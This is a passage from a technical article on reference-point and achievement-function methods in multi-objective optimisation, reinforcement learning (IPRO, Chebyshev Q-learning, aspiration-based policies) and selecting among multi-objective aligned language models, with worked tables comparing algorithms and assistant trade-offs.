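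The effect is larger in one of the test problems, where both objectives are costs and the front is a quarter circle around the ideal point (0, 0). The middle of the front is nearest to the reference point (0.1, 0.1), but if the reference point is (−0.1, −0.1), the two ends are nearest and the middle is farthest. The achievement function selects the middle for both reference points.

This led Tanabe and Li to correct the 2019 study, which had concluded that R-NSGA-II and g-NSGA-II fail when the reference point is far from the front. Both algorithms had missed the region around the best achievement value, but R-NSGA-II had found the region around the nearest option, and g-NSGA-II had found the third kind of region, which grows to include the whole front when the point lies beyond the ideal.

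The correction explains the behaviour but doesn't make it more useful. Someone who asks for the best of everything probably doesn't want an option from one end of the front. Tanabe and Li favour the region around the nearest option, which they consider the most intuitive, and advise against the third kind unless the decision maker already knows the front's shape. For choosing one policy, the region around the best achievement value seems safer, because making the request more ambitious by the same amount on both objectives doesn't push the result to an end of the front.

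The definitions also affect how researchers score algorithms. Tanabe and Li reviewed 14 measures and used them, along with two that ignore preferences, to rank the six aimed algorithms. These are some of the rankings on the quarter-circle problem with a reference point of (0.5, 0.5), where 1 is best:

| Algorithm | Best achievement value | Average distance to the point | Coverage around the nearest option | Expanding hypercube |
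|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-NSGA-II | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| r-NSGA-II | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| g-NSGA-II | 5 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| PBEA | 1 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| RMEAD2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| MOEA/D-NUMS | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The expanding hypercube measures how quickly a box growing around the reference point takes in the population. Tight clusters score well on it, so R-NSGA-II comes first on this measure and last on coverage, while g-NSGA-II comes last on this measure and first on coverage. g-NSGA-II did poorly in 2019 mainly on problems with three or more objectives, which is consistent with its good coverage here on a problem with two. Which algorithm is better therefore depends on the measure. The first column is the most relevant for a developer who needs one assistant, and PBEA and MOEA/D-NUMS lead it because both use an achievement function.

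### Answering any request and mapping the front

In 2019, Li and colleagues also tested whether an algorithm aimed at reference points can map the whole front if it gets enough of them. They spread many points evenly and ran R-NSGA-II and PBEA on problems with 3 to 100 objectives. R-NSGA-II was among the most competitive algorithms, alongside NSGA-III and MOEA/D, although it spaced its solutions unevenly. PBEA was weak with few objectives but improved as the number of objectives grew.

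Büsing, Goetzmann and colleagues (2012) proved a theoretical counterpart to this result in *Reference Point Methods and Approximation in Multicriteria Optimization*. They showed that an efficient algorithm for approximately answering every reference-point request gives an efficient algorithm for approximating the whole front, and vice versa. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The main theorem covers problems with separate alternatives, such as routes or schedules, and a fixed number of costs to minimise. The reference point r must be at or beyond the ideal point.

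Call a set of options an α-approximation of the front if, for every Pareto-optimal option y*, the set contains some y′ that costs at most α times as much on each objective. With α = 1.1, y′ costs at most 10 per cent more. The value of an option y for a request is

‖r‖ + ‖y − r‖,

where the bars stand for a measure of size such as the Chebyshev distance from zero, and lower is better. The first term is the same for every option, so it doesn't change which is best. But without it, the best value could be zero, and no percentage error would then be allowed.

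One direction of the proof is short. Let y* be the best option for the request and y′ its stand-in from the set. Since y′ is at most αy* on each objective, y′ − r is at most α(y* − r) + (α − 1)r. Taking sizes gives

‖y′ − r‖ ≤ α‖y* − r‖ + (α − 1)‖r‖.

Adding ‖r‖ to both sides shows that the value of y′ is at most α times the best possible value. A good approximation of the front therefore contains a good solution for every reference point.

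In the other direction, the software uses requests to build the map. It lays a grid over the possible costs and checks, for each grid point g, whether some option is at least as good as g on every objective. For each check, it sets the weight on objective i to 1/(gᵢ − rᵢ), so that g's weighted Chebyshev distance from r is exactly 1. If the answer to the request has a value no worse than g's, it is at least as good as g on every objective. If not, no option beats g by a factor of α on every objective. This direction loses accuracy, since the proof requires answers within about 0.8 per cent to get a map within 21 per cent.

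The theorem applies only partly to the assistants' scores because they are to be maximised. It still holds if the software can place the reference point anywhere at or beyond the ideal. It fails if the point stays at the ideal and only the weights change, because an important option can then have substitutes that score almost as well under every set of weights. This is a modest theoretical argument for letting people move the reference point as well as the weights.

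The result implies that a method that reliably answers every possible request could also map the Pareto front, so reference points cannot make an intractable problem easy in general. They save computation when only a few requests are needed, because answering one request can take less computation than mapping the whole front.

### Mapping, aiming or doing some of each

How much work a developer saves by stating the reference point before the search depends mostly on the number of objectives. Mapping a front with ten steps in each direction takes about 10 options for two objectives, but about 10,000 for five. When each option takes a lot of resources to produce, mapping is realistic for two objectives and perhaps three. Ordinary algorithms also did well on two objectives in 2019, so there is little reason to aim the search at a reference point in that case unless even ten options would take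 too many resources.

A map can also be reused if the developer changes the levels from (70, 70) to (85, 40) or a colleague wants different ones, because the software only has to recalculate the achievement values. After an aimed search, the same change may require another search.

If the developer states the reference point after the search, a badly placed point can't misdirect the search. However, the search may cover the front too coarsely. If it finds only policies A, B, D and E, the developer won't learn from it that C is possible. Stating the point before the search focuses more effort on one area, but the developer has to know roughly where to look.

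The decision maker learns more by seeing the whole front before stating a reference point, at least with two objectives. The front shows how much of one objective must be given up to improve the other at each point, and it makes an unrealistic reference point obvious. It also gives the ranges the software needs to scale the objectives. With five or more objectives, people struggle to take in a whole front, so much of this advantage disappears.

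*Integrating Approximation and Interactive Decision Making in Multicriteria Optimization* proposes a compromise. The software first makes a rough map of the front, the decision maker uses reference points to show where to refine it, and an interactive method then fine-tunes the choice. A developer limited to eight candidates might spread the first four along the front and place the other four near whatever looked best. The developer could then see from the first four that a request was unrealistic before using all eight on it.

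## Training a policy for a reference point

Training a policy for a reference point is harder than using the point to choose from a list of policies, because the achievement function is poorly suited to most training algorithms.

In reinforcement learning, a program observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards. Later rewards usually count for less, with each further step multiplying the reward by a factor γ slightly below 1. When there are several objectives, each reward rₜ is a vector with one entry per objective, and so is the return. Chance affects most runs, so researchers describe a policy by its vector of expected returns:

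v = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ...].

For the six assistants, the pairs of scores play the part of v.

### Scoring each reward separately

The simplest approach is to apply the achievement function to the reward at each step and add up the results, which turns the problem into ordinary reinforcement learning with a single reward. *Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond et al., 2025) gives an example of how this goes wrong. At each step, an agent can collect a package for a reward of (3, 0) or deliver one for (0, 3). With γ = 0.9, always collecting gives a return of (30, 0), and alternating gives about (15.8, 14.2).

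If both reference levels are zero, the smaller entry of each reward is 0 for either action, and the small added sum is also the same. Always collecting and alternating therefore get the same total, although the smallest return is 0 for always collecting and 14.2 for alternating. The function can distinguish the two policies only if it is applied after the rewards are added up.

Scoring each step separately suits some problems. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that hits things. The risk of injury rises steeply with the force of an impact, so many light bumps don't add up to one hard crash.

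### Why step-by-step updates fail

Most reinforcement learning methods depend on the Bellman equation, which splits the value of an action into its immediate reward and the value of what follows. A weighted sum of objectives splits in the same way, because adding two reward vectors and then weighting the result gives the same total as weighting each vector first and then adding. The best way to continue therefore doesn't depend on what the agent has earned so far. *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives this convenience as the main reason weighted sums are popular.

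A minimum does not split. Suppose an agent can continue in three ways, with remaining returns of (6, 0), (0, 6) or (2, 2), and both reference levels are again zero. The table gives the smaller entry of the continuation alone and of the total return:

| Continuation | On its own | After earning (10, 2) | After earning (2, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 0) | 0 | 2 | **8** |
| (0, 6) | 0 | **8** | 2 |
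| (2, 2) | **2** | 4 | 4 |

A method that looks only at the future picks (2, 2), which is never the best choice here. The right choice depends on what the agent has already earned. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) states more generally that non-linear functions do not distribute over the sum of immediate and future returns, which invalidates the Bellman equation. A common fix is to add the rewards earned so far to the state, so that the policy can take them into account. This makes the problem larger, because what used to be one state becomes many.

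### Scoring the average or averaging the scores

The developer must also decide whether to apply the achievement function to the policy's expected returns, or to apply it to each run's returns and average the scores. Both methods give the same result for a weighted sum, but they can select different policies for an achievement function.

Suppose the developer wants (70, 70) and could send each user to B or D at random with equal probability. With ε = 0.01, the prototype function gives:

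| Policy | Score of the average outcome | Average of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| C for every user | −8.16 | **−8.16** |
| B or D at random | **−5.10** | −20.10 |

The mixture averages 65 on both objectives, so it is better if the developer scores the average. But each user gets an assistant that is 20 points short on one objective, so C is better if the developer scores each user's experience. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives a more extreme example, in which one policy has expected returns 50 per cent higher than another's on both objectives but scores zero in every run.

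According to Mertens and colleagues, the choice depends on who the result affects. A company that processes thousands of videos a day cares about average power use and delay, but a patient undergoes a treatment once, so the average outcome over many patients matters little to them.

Both can matter in one problem. Mertens and colleagues imagine three workers sharing three tasks that involve a toxic substance. On the worst task, the most skilled worker receives an average dose of 17.5 a day, while the other two would receive 28 and 56. In their model, harm from a single day's dose rises most steeply around 25, which favours leaving the skilled worker on that task. But over a 30-day month that dose adds up to 525, well above 400, where harm from the monthly total rises most steeply. Designing a schedule only for daily harm therefore neglects monthly harm, and Mertens and colleagues argue that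 existing methods cannot handle both at once.

A developer faces a similar problem if helpfulness matters on average but one very harmful conversation is unacceptable. The developer has to specify which kind of average each level in the reference point (70, 70) refers to, because the numbers alone don't determine it.

### Random policies fill the dents

In *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove that when policies may choose their actions at random, their expected returns form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and no dents. Maximizing a weighted sum of the returns, with positive weights, can then find every Pareto-optimal policy, which is not true in general when policies must be deterministic.

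Reference points still have an advantage on the flat faces. Every mixture of B and D has scores that add up to 130. At equal weights they all tie, and at any other weights one of the pure assistants beats all the mixtures, so no choice of weights selects one particular mixture. The reference point (75, 55) selects the mixture that sends five users in six to B. Qiu and colleagues likewise consider Chebyshev weights easier to control than the weights in a sum.

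Many decision makers nevertheless want deterministic policies. Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé (2022), in *Pareto Conditioned Networks*, give the example of a hydroelectric dam, whose managers would not accept a policy with some probability of draining the reservoir onto the towns below, even if it were optimal on average. Röpke and colleagues add that doctors need treatment protocols that people can interpret.

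The dam example is an objection to scoring policies by their average return. A deterministic policy only partly answers it, because the weather can still make one run much worse than another. A better reason to insist on determinism is that people need a decision they can explain and repeat. Memory can also replace some of the randomness. For example, the package agent can reach a balanced return by remembering its last action and alternating. But the front of deterministic policies can still have dents.

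### Chebyshev Q-learning

In 2013, Van Moffaert and colleagues put a Chebyshev function into Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the future return of each action in each state. Their version keeps a separate estimate Qᵢ(s, a) for each objective and treats as best the action that minimises

maxᵢ wᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − zᵢ|,

where zᵢ is the best value found so far for objective i plus a small constant. *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making* (2022) credits the method with finding Pareto-optimal solutions whatever the shape of the front.

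That is true of the function but not of the learning method. The estimates cover only future rewards, so the method can make the mistake shown in the table of continuations above. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* re-tested the method and notes that it is not guaranteed to converge to a Pareto-optimal policy.

That re-test also shows how a common measure, hypervolume, can hide the problem. Hypervolume is the size of the region that the discovered policies dominate, measured from a fixed bad point. All the methods ended with similar hypervolumes on a standard test in which a submarine looks for treasure. Among the assistants, A, B, D and E together have a hypervolume of 2,700 measured from (20, 20), and adding C raises it only to 2,844. A method that missed C, the only balanced assistant, would therefore lose about 5 per cent of the hypervolume.

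### Smoothing the Chebyshev function

The kinks in the Chebyshev function also make it awkward for algorithms that improve a policy in small steps. The smooth version replaces the maximum with

μ log Σᵢ exp(λᵢ(zᵢ − vᵢ) / μ),

where zᵢ is a value slightly above the best possible return on objective i, λᵢ is the weight and μ sets the amount of smoothing. For m objectives, the result exceeds the true maximum by at most μ log m.

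Too much smoothing brings back the problem with weighted sums. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that the smooth function approaches the ordinary Chebyshev function as μ shrinks and a weighted sum as μ grows. For the assistants, with z at (95, 95) and weights of one half, C has the lowest value when μ is below about 18. Above that, B and D tie for the lowest value and C can't be selected. Qiu and colleagues prove that with a small enough μ, the smooth function can select every Pareto-optimal policy, including deterministic ones. They also prove that with positive weights, it selects no policy that is only weakly Pareto optimal.

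They also give algorithms with guarantees, for both the ordinary and the smooth function. These rest on the fact that the largest of several shortfalls equals the highest weighted average of them. Each round of training has three parts:

1. The algorithm raises the weight on the objective with the largest shortfall.
2. It updates its estimate of the best possible return on each objective.
3. It finds the best policy for the current weighted sum, giving extra credit to actions it has rarely tried.

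The third part uses a weighted sum, so the Bellman equation applies again. The final policy picks one of the policies from all the rounds at random and follows it to the end of the run. For the assistants with equal preferences, the rounds would settle into switching between B and D, giving close to an even mixture of the two. The even mixture's largest shortfall from (95, 95) is 30, compared with 33 for C. The mixture is therefore the better choice when mixtures are allowed, but the algorithm would never produce C for a developer who has to release one system. Qiu and colleagues leave the deterministic case open.

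The number of samples needed grows with 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error requires about four times as many samples. A second version explores the environment once, without any preferences, and then computes a policy for each set of weights the decision maker tries. This suits a dialogue with the decision maker, because aspiration levels can be converted into Chebyshev weights. However, the guarantees hold only for environments with a finite number of states, and the number of samples grows with the square of that number.

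*Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that varying the Chebyshev weights reaches every weakly Pareto-optimal policy if each problem is solved optimally, but training a neural network seldom guarantees an optimal solution.

### Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation

Many methods split a multi-objective problem into a series of single-objective ones. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (Felten, Talbi and Danoy, 2023) traces this strategy to evolutionary search. Usually each single-objective problem has its own weights, but Röpke and colleagues' Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO) uses a series of reference points instead. IPRO applies in practice an idea similar to Büsing and colleagues' theorem that a method that can solve the problem for every reference point can also map the front.

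IPRO begins by training one policy for each objective alone. For the assistants, this produces A and E, which together give the ideal point (95, 95). IPRO also needs a lower bound on the nadir, here (20, 20). The rectangle between these two points contains every policy it has yet to find.

IPRO then sends a reference point to an "oracle", a training procedure that looks for a Pareto-optimal policy better than the reference point on every objective. The first query is the lower corner, (20, 20), and the oracle returns C. IPRO can now rule out the region worse than C on both objectives, because C is preferable to any policy there, and the region better than C on both, because C is Pareto-optimal. Two smaller rectangles remain, one for more helpful policies and one for more harmless ones. Their lower corners, (62, 20) and (20, 62), become the next queries. If the oracle finds nothing above a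 corner, IPRO rules out that whole rectangle.

| Query | Policy found | Largest possible error afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | A and E | 75 |
| (20, 20) | C | 33 |
| (62, 20) | B | 33 |
| (20, 62) | D | 15 |
| the four remaining corners | none | 0 |

The last column is the error bound. Any undiscovered policy must lie below the upper corner of a remaining rectangle. IPRO therefore measures the distance from each upper corner to the nearest known policy, using the larger of the two score differences, and reports the largest distance. After the first query, the upper corners are (95, 62) and (62, 95). Each is 33 points from C, so no undiscovered policy can be more than 33 points better than the nearest known one on either objective. The true error at that stage is 18, because B is 18 points more helpful than C.

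A developer willing to accept an error of 15 could stop after three queries. For ranges of 75 points, the method never needs more than 9 queries to reach that error with two objectives. The limit rises to 61 with three objectives and 2,101 with five, so the method scales poorly with the number of objectives, as does any other way of mapping a front.

The oracle in the experiments maximises an achievement function with the small added sum, dividing each objective by its range. Because that function is not order-representing, the selected policy may narrowly miss the reference point, and the theory corrects for this by requiring slightly more than is needed. Röpke and colleagues also describe an oracle that avoids the problem by maximising the sum of the objectives with the reference levels as minimums.

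They adapted three standard algorithms to train the policies. PPO and A2C adjust a policy directly in the direction that raises its score. With an achievement function, that direction depends mostly on the objective with the smallest scaled surplus, so training concentrates on improving that objective. DQN estimates the value of actions, as Q-learning does. Its adapted version uses the rewards earned in the current run instead of their average over many runs, as the formula requires, so it does not optimise quite the right quantity. All the networks take the reference point as an input, so what they learn from one query can be reused in the next.

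The error bound assumes that the oracle is never wrong. Finding a deterministic policy with memory that beats a given reference point is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known, and a trained network may well miss a policy that exists. IPRO corrects its map if a later result contradicts an earlier exclusion, but errors that no later query exposes remain. With neural networks, the bound's reliability therefore depends on how well they are trained.

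### Results in three environments

Röpke and colleagues compared IPRO with three other methods. Two of them, GPI-LS and Envelope, train policies for weighted sums. The third, Pareto Conditioned Networks (PCN), is closer to a reference-point method. It trains one network on its own past runs to predict, from a state and the return that followed, which action was taken. The decision maker then asks for a return that the network has learned to reach. PCN was designed for environments in which the same actions always have the same results.

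The table shows the error of each method's final front, with the spread over five runs. The error is the distance from the front to the Pareto-optimal policy it approximates worst, so lower is better. The columns have different units.

| Method | Deep Sea Treasure | Minecart | MO-Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPRO with PPO | **0.0 ± 0.0** | 0.66 ± 0.07 | 5.75 ± 1.22 |
| IPRO with A2C | 0.2 ± 0.4 | 0.54 ± 0.11 | **2.84 ± 0.39** |
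| IPRO with DQN | **0.0 ± 0.0** | 1.11 ± 0.01 | 15.02 ± 1.42 |
| PCN | **0.0 ± 0.0** | 0.67 ± 0.2 | 18.95 ± 1.76 |
| GPI-LS | 5.2 ± 2.71 | **0.42 ± 0.0** | 8.5 ± 0.12 |
| Envelope | 28.6 ± 46.77 | **0.42 ± 0.01** | 11.41 ± 0.62 |

Deep Sea Treasure is the test in which a submarine looks for treasure while trying to save fuel. Its front curves inward in places, so the two weighted-sum methods could not find every policy on it. IPRO found the whole front in every run with PPO and DQN. PCN did equally well and usually needed less experience, because it learns many policies at once.

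The weighted-sum methods did best on Minecart, in which a cart must collect two kinds of ore while saving fuel. Its designers gave it a front without dents, so weighted sums have no handicap there. IPRO did better on a second measure, the largest loss to any simulated decision maker from having to choose from the method's front, but only with PPO and A2C. The simulated decision makers also tended to dislike risk.

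In MO-Reacher, the four objectives are to stay close to each of four balls arranged in a circle. IPRO with A2C had the lowest error by a wide margin and IPRO with PPO came second, although both needed more experience than the other methods. IPRO with DQN did worse than both weighted-sum methods.

Röpke and colleagues conclude that IPRO matches or outperforms methods that make stronger assumptions, but it does worse than some of them on Minecart's error measure, and its results depend heavily on the algorithm used as the oracle. The results better support using IPRO with PPO or A2C as a default when the shape of the front is unknown, and weighted sums when the front is known to have no dents. In some cases the true front was unknown, so the researchers measured error against the best policies pooled from all the methods, and a policy that every method missed would not count as an error.

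IPRO generates its own reference points, and the decision maker then chooses from the finished front. A developer who already knows they want (70, 70) needs only one query to the oracle, but does not get the error bound, which comes from the whole series of queries.

### Policies that aim for a target and no more

All these methods maximize a score. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) seeks to avoid this. The user specifies an aspiration set, which is a convex set of acceptable expected totals, and the agent's task is to achieve an expected total inside it. The quantities measured need not be things the user wants more of. For example, if the user orders ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each, eleven pieces would not be a better result.

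The first step is to determine which expected totals the agent can reach. These totals form a convex set, but it may have a very large number of corners, so Dima and colleagues pick a few deterministic reference policies, one more than the number of quantities measured. With two quantities, the expected totals of the three policies form the corners of a triangle, called the reference simplex. The agent can reach any point inside it by mixing the three policies.

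In each state, the agent chooses an action as follows:

1. It picks one candidate action freely, by any criterion the designers like.
2. It picks further candidates that lead towards each corner of the simplex, to offset the first.
3. It shifts the aspiration set, and shrinks it if necessary, until it fits within what each candidate can achieve.
4. It finds probabilities for the candidates that keep the average result inside the original set, with the highest possible probability for the free choice.
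5. It draws an action at random with these probabilities and remembers the aspiration set that goes with it.

Suppose an agent has to choose an assistant for each user, and the aspiration set is the single point (60, 58). The reference policies are B, D and a poor assistant that scores 10 on both objectives. If the agent freely chooses C, it can send 87 per cent of users there, but it has to send about 7 per cent to B and 6 per cent to the poor assistant to bring the average down to exactly (60, 58).

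When a task has many steps, the agent passes its aspiration on from state to state. Suppose its aspiration for a single quantity is 10. The action it chooses freely can deliver 12 to 16, and an offsetting action can deliver 4 to 8. The agent gives the first an aspiration of 12 and the second an aspiration of 8, and picks each with probability one half. If it draws the first, chance then leads to one of two equally likely states, where the rest of the task can deliver 14 to 18 or 10 to 14. Since 12 was at the bottom of the first action's range, the new aspiration is at the bottom of the new state's range. It is 14 in one state and 10 in the other, which gives the required average of 12.

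The guarantee follows from repeating this argument. At every step, the average of the new aspirations lies inside the old one, and at the end of the task there is nothing left to earn. So if the first aspiration set overlaps the reference simplex, the expected total lies inside the set. The total from a single run can still fall outside it. In the example, the agent averages 10 by aiming for 12 half the time and 8 the other half. Designers can use the free choice to prefer actions with less variable results.

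The method needs a complete model of an environment that has finitely many states and cannot return to an earlier one. Dima and colleagues expect that reinforcement learning could estimate the reference policies in more complicated settings, but they have only preliminary results for a single quantity.

### Should a policy use the surplus?

The agent that sends 6 per cent of users to a poor assistant looks absurd from Wierzbicki's point of view. C exceeds (60, 58) on both objectives, and a perfect staff would deliver C to everybody. The problem comes partly from the request. If the developer had asked for at least 60 and at least 58, the agent could send every user to C, but, like Simon's satisficer, it would have no reason to prefer C to F.

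Dima and colleagues accept this loss because a policy that maximises an imperfect score may reach a very high score in an unintended way, often by taking extreme or nonsensical actions. They also mention Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. An agent that only has to land inside a set has many acceptable actions to choose from, and its designers can use that freedom to make it more cautious.

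They suggest avoiding states from which the agent could make the environment very unpredictable, whether through a fault or on purpose. Another suggestion is to stay close to a default policy, such as one learned from watching people do similar tasks. They advise against maximising these safety measures too, since that could go wrong in the same way. Instead, the agent should choose actions at random, with safer actions more likely, because a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way.

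The two sides have different situations in mind. Wierzbicki's software proposes a plan to a person, who can reject it or change the levels before anything happens. Dima and colleagues' agent acts directly on the world, and people may not notice a bad shortcut until later. The amount of optimization also differs. Picking C over F from six finished assistants involves very little, and the developer can test C again before releasing it. Training a policy over millions of steps to raise the same scores gives it far more opportunity to exploit mistakes in the scoring.

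So using the surplus seems right when choosing from a short list of tested candidates, but riskier as a training goal. But stopping at the target gives only partial protection. If the target is very demanding, the agent may have to do nearly everything a maximiser would do to reach it. If the scores leave out something important, a policy inside the aspiration set can still do badly on it. The argument for random choice also assumes that harmful actions are rare among the acceptable ones. The safety case still rests on argument, because Dima and colleagues' numerical experiments measured how long the search for reference policies takes, not whether the agents behave more safely.

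### Steering a long-run average into a target set

*An Online Multi-Objective Policy Gradient for Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, by Misra, Wisniewski and Bujorianu, describes a more recent method in which the target is again a set, but the agent doesn't need a model of its environment. The method trains a policy to bring the running average of its rewards into a convex set, even if an opponent controls part of the environment. It builds on a 1956 theorem by David Blackwell. Whenever the average is outside the set, the algorithm finds the nearest point in the set and trains the policy on rewards in that direction. Once the average is inside, there is no direction to reward, so the algorithm stops steering the policy.

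Suppose a developer wants an average of at least 60 on both objectives, and the averages so far are 50 for helpfulness and 65 for the other objective. The nearest acceptable point is (60, 65), so the next round of training counts only helpfulness. If the averages were (50, 50), both objectives would count equally. Like Qiu and colleagues' algorithm, this method uses a weighted sum whose weights keep changing, and it reaches its target by averaging different behaviour over time.

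Misra and colleagues tested the method on a simulated room with a heat pump, in which the opponent controlled the weather and the number of people. The averages after 180 days were:

| Method | Distance from the target set | Discomfort (°C) | Humidity violation | Cost (euros per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | – | at most 0.5 | at most 0.03 | at most 0.20 |
| Misra and colleagues | 0.064 | 0.524 | 0.029 | 0.207 |
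| Fixed equal weights | 0.116 | 0.612 | 0.020 | 0.195 |
| Fifteen learners, one per direction | 0.209 | 0.658 | 0.036 | 0.209 |
| Best comfort within limits on the rest | 0.316 | 0.804 | 0.012 | 0.201 |
| Thermostat | 3.208 | 0.003 | 0.190 | 0.115 |

Discomfort is how many degrees too hot or too cold the room was at each step, so hot and cold spells could not cancel out. The new method came closest to the target but still missed it slightly on comfort and cost. Its lead over fixed equal weights is only about two standard errors, with 12 runs of each method.

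In a second test, an operator changed the target on day 120 to allow much less discomfort and a slightly higher cost. Without any retuning, the algorithm again reduced its distance to the target set, until the distance levelled off. Misra and colleagues take the levelling off as a sign that the new target was at the limit of what their policies could achieve.

The dispute over surplus hardly matters in this room, because the target was barely attainable. Fixed weights left a third of the humidity allowance unused while missing the comfort level by 0.11 degrees. Misra and colleagues' method used nearly all of that allowance and reduced the discomfort, a change an achievement function would also have favored. The two approaches would differ only in milder conditions, with all three averages inside the target. Misra and colleagues' method would then stop seeking improvements, while an achievement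 function would still favor making the room cheaper to run and more comfortable.

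## Target levels in language-model training and selection

A language model's scores usually come from reward models, which are separate models trained to predict people's preferences. People see two replies to the same request and pick the better one. The reward model learns a number r for each reply, so that the probability of someone preferring reply y₁ to reply y₂ is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y₁) − r(y₂)))).

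A reply that scores one point higher than another should therefore win about 73 per cent of the time. A developer who cares about several objectives can train a reward model for each. To score an assistant, the developer collects its replies to many requests, runs them through every reward model and averages each model's scores. This gives the assistant one score per objective, like the six assistants.

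### Where the candidates come from

*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024) describes several ways to produce models with different trade-offs. The most direct is to train a model on a weighted sum of the rewards, which takes a new training run for every set of weights. In the paper's experiments, each run took 18 hours on three processors.

Merging takes less computation. The developer trains one specialist for each objective, then averages the specialists' parameters in different proportions. But models that behave identically can have different parameters, and averaging them can produce a worse model. In one experiment, researchers reversed the signs of two sets of parameters in one specialist. The reversals cancelled out, so the specialist behaved as before, but the merged models became noticeably worse.

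A model can also learn to follow weights or scores given in its prompt if each training example is labeled with them. The user then enters the values they want. Asking for scores is close to stating a reference point, and Pareto Conditioned Networks work in a similar way. However, the model is not guaranteed to achieve a combination that was missing from its training data.

The paper's own method, MOD, combines the specialists while they generate text. For each possible next word, it raises each specialist's probability to the power of that specialist's weight and multiplies the results, then rescales the products so they sum to one. For example, the helpful specialist might start a reply with "Sure" 90 per cent of the time and "Sorry" 10 per cent, while the harmless specialist starts with "Sure" 20 per cent of the time and "Sorry" 80 per cent. With equal weights, MOD would start with "Sure"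 60 per cent of the time. Changing the weights needs no further training.

### Weights are still the usual choice

Most of this research uses weights. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) describes combining objectives with fixed or changing weights as common practice and cites the commercial model Kimi k1.5 as an example of fixed weights. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) found that nearly all earlier work on training language models for several objectives used weighted sums. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) reports the same of reinforcement learning more widely, although a smooth Chebyshev function was the most robust choice in its own tests on fronts with deep dents.

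Choosing weights remains difficult. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, give the example of a user who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness. A model trained with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 may still not behave as that user intended. A smaller group of methods uses target levels, usually as floors or as the boundary of a target set.

### Choosing among 23 published models

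An achievement function can also choose among models that someone else trained with weights. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* gives scores for 23 versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model: three specialists, ten MOD combinations and ten merged models. The table shows nine of them. The author calculated the last two columns, using a reference point of (0.5, 0.3, 0.5) and ε = 0.01. The weights in brackets are for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour.

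| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour | Total | Achievement value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness specialist | 1.91 | −1.15 | −0.44 | 0.32 | −1.46 |
| Harmlessness specialist | −0.83 | 1.62 | 0.61 | 1.40 | −1.33 |
| Humour specialist | −0.11 | 0.45 | 1.64 | **1.98** | −0.60 |
| MOD (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 1.60 | −0.84 | −0.04 | 0.72 | −1.15 |
| MOD (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.99 | −0.26 | 0.36 | 1.09 | −0.56 |
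| MOD (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 1.50 | −0.20 |
| MOD (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | −0.65 | 1.42 | 0.74 | 1.51 | −1.15 |
| MOD, equal weights | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.32 | −0.35 |
| Merged, equal weights | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 1.17 | **−0.08** |

Equal weights select the humour specialist from the 23 models, whose helpfulness score is −0.11. The reference point selects the evenly merged model, which misses each target level by at most 0.08. Dividing each miss by the objective's range, or by the distance from its reference level to the ideal, does not change this choice.

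No other weights select the merged model either, because it sits in a dent in the front, as C does. If the developer raises the weight on helpfulness to one half and gives the others a quarter each, the selection jumps to MOD (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), which has a harmlessness score of −0.84. A mixture of 70 per cent MOD (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and 30 per cent MOD (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) would average 0.498, 0.244 and 0.474, which is better than the merged model on all three objectives. At any weights, therefore, at least one of those two models has a higher weighted total than the merged model.

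The dent is shallow, with a margin of at most 0.024, and the published scores have no error bars, so more testing might remove it. The calculation also doesn't show that the merged model is better, because the reference point is invented and lies close to that model's scores. MOD beats merging by 0.44 to 0.39 at equal weights on the weighted score, which is the paper's own measure.

The weights used to produce a model are also an unreliable guide to the weights under which it scores well. For example, MOD with equal weights has a much lower total than the humour specialist. This may be because the training and combination formulas also penalise moving far from the original model, and the totals don't include that penalty.

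### Floors applied while the text is generated

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) introduces SITAlign, which maximises one reward and sets minimum levels for the others. This is the threshold method, applied to each word as the model generates it. The paper calls the method satisficing, after Simon, although Simon's decision maker doesn't maximise anything.

Let Qᵢ(z) be the expected score of the finished reply on objective i if the next word is z. SITAlign looks for the next-word probabilities π that

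maximise E[Q₁(z)] − β KL(π, π₀), subject to E[Qᵢ(z)] ≥ bᵢ for every other objective i.

KL(π, π₀) measures how far π moves from the starting model's probabilities π₀, β sets the penalty for moving, and bᵢ is the floor. The dual method replaces each floor with a multiplier λᵢ, which is zero or more. For given multipliers, the best probabilities have a simple form:

π(z) is proportional to π₀(z) exp((Q₁(z) + Σᵢ λᵢQᵢ(z)) / β).

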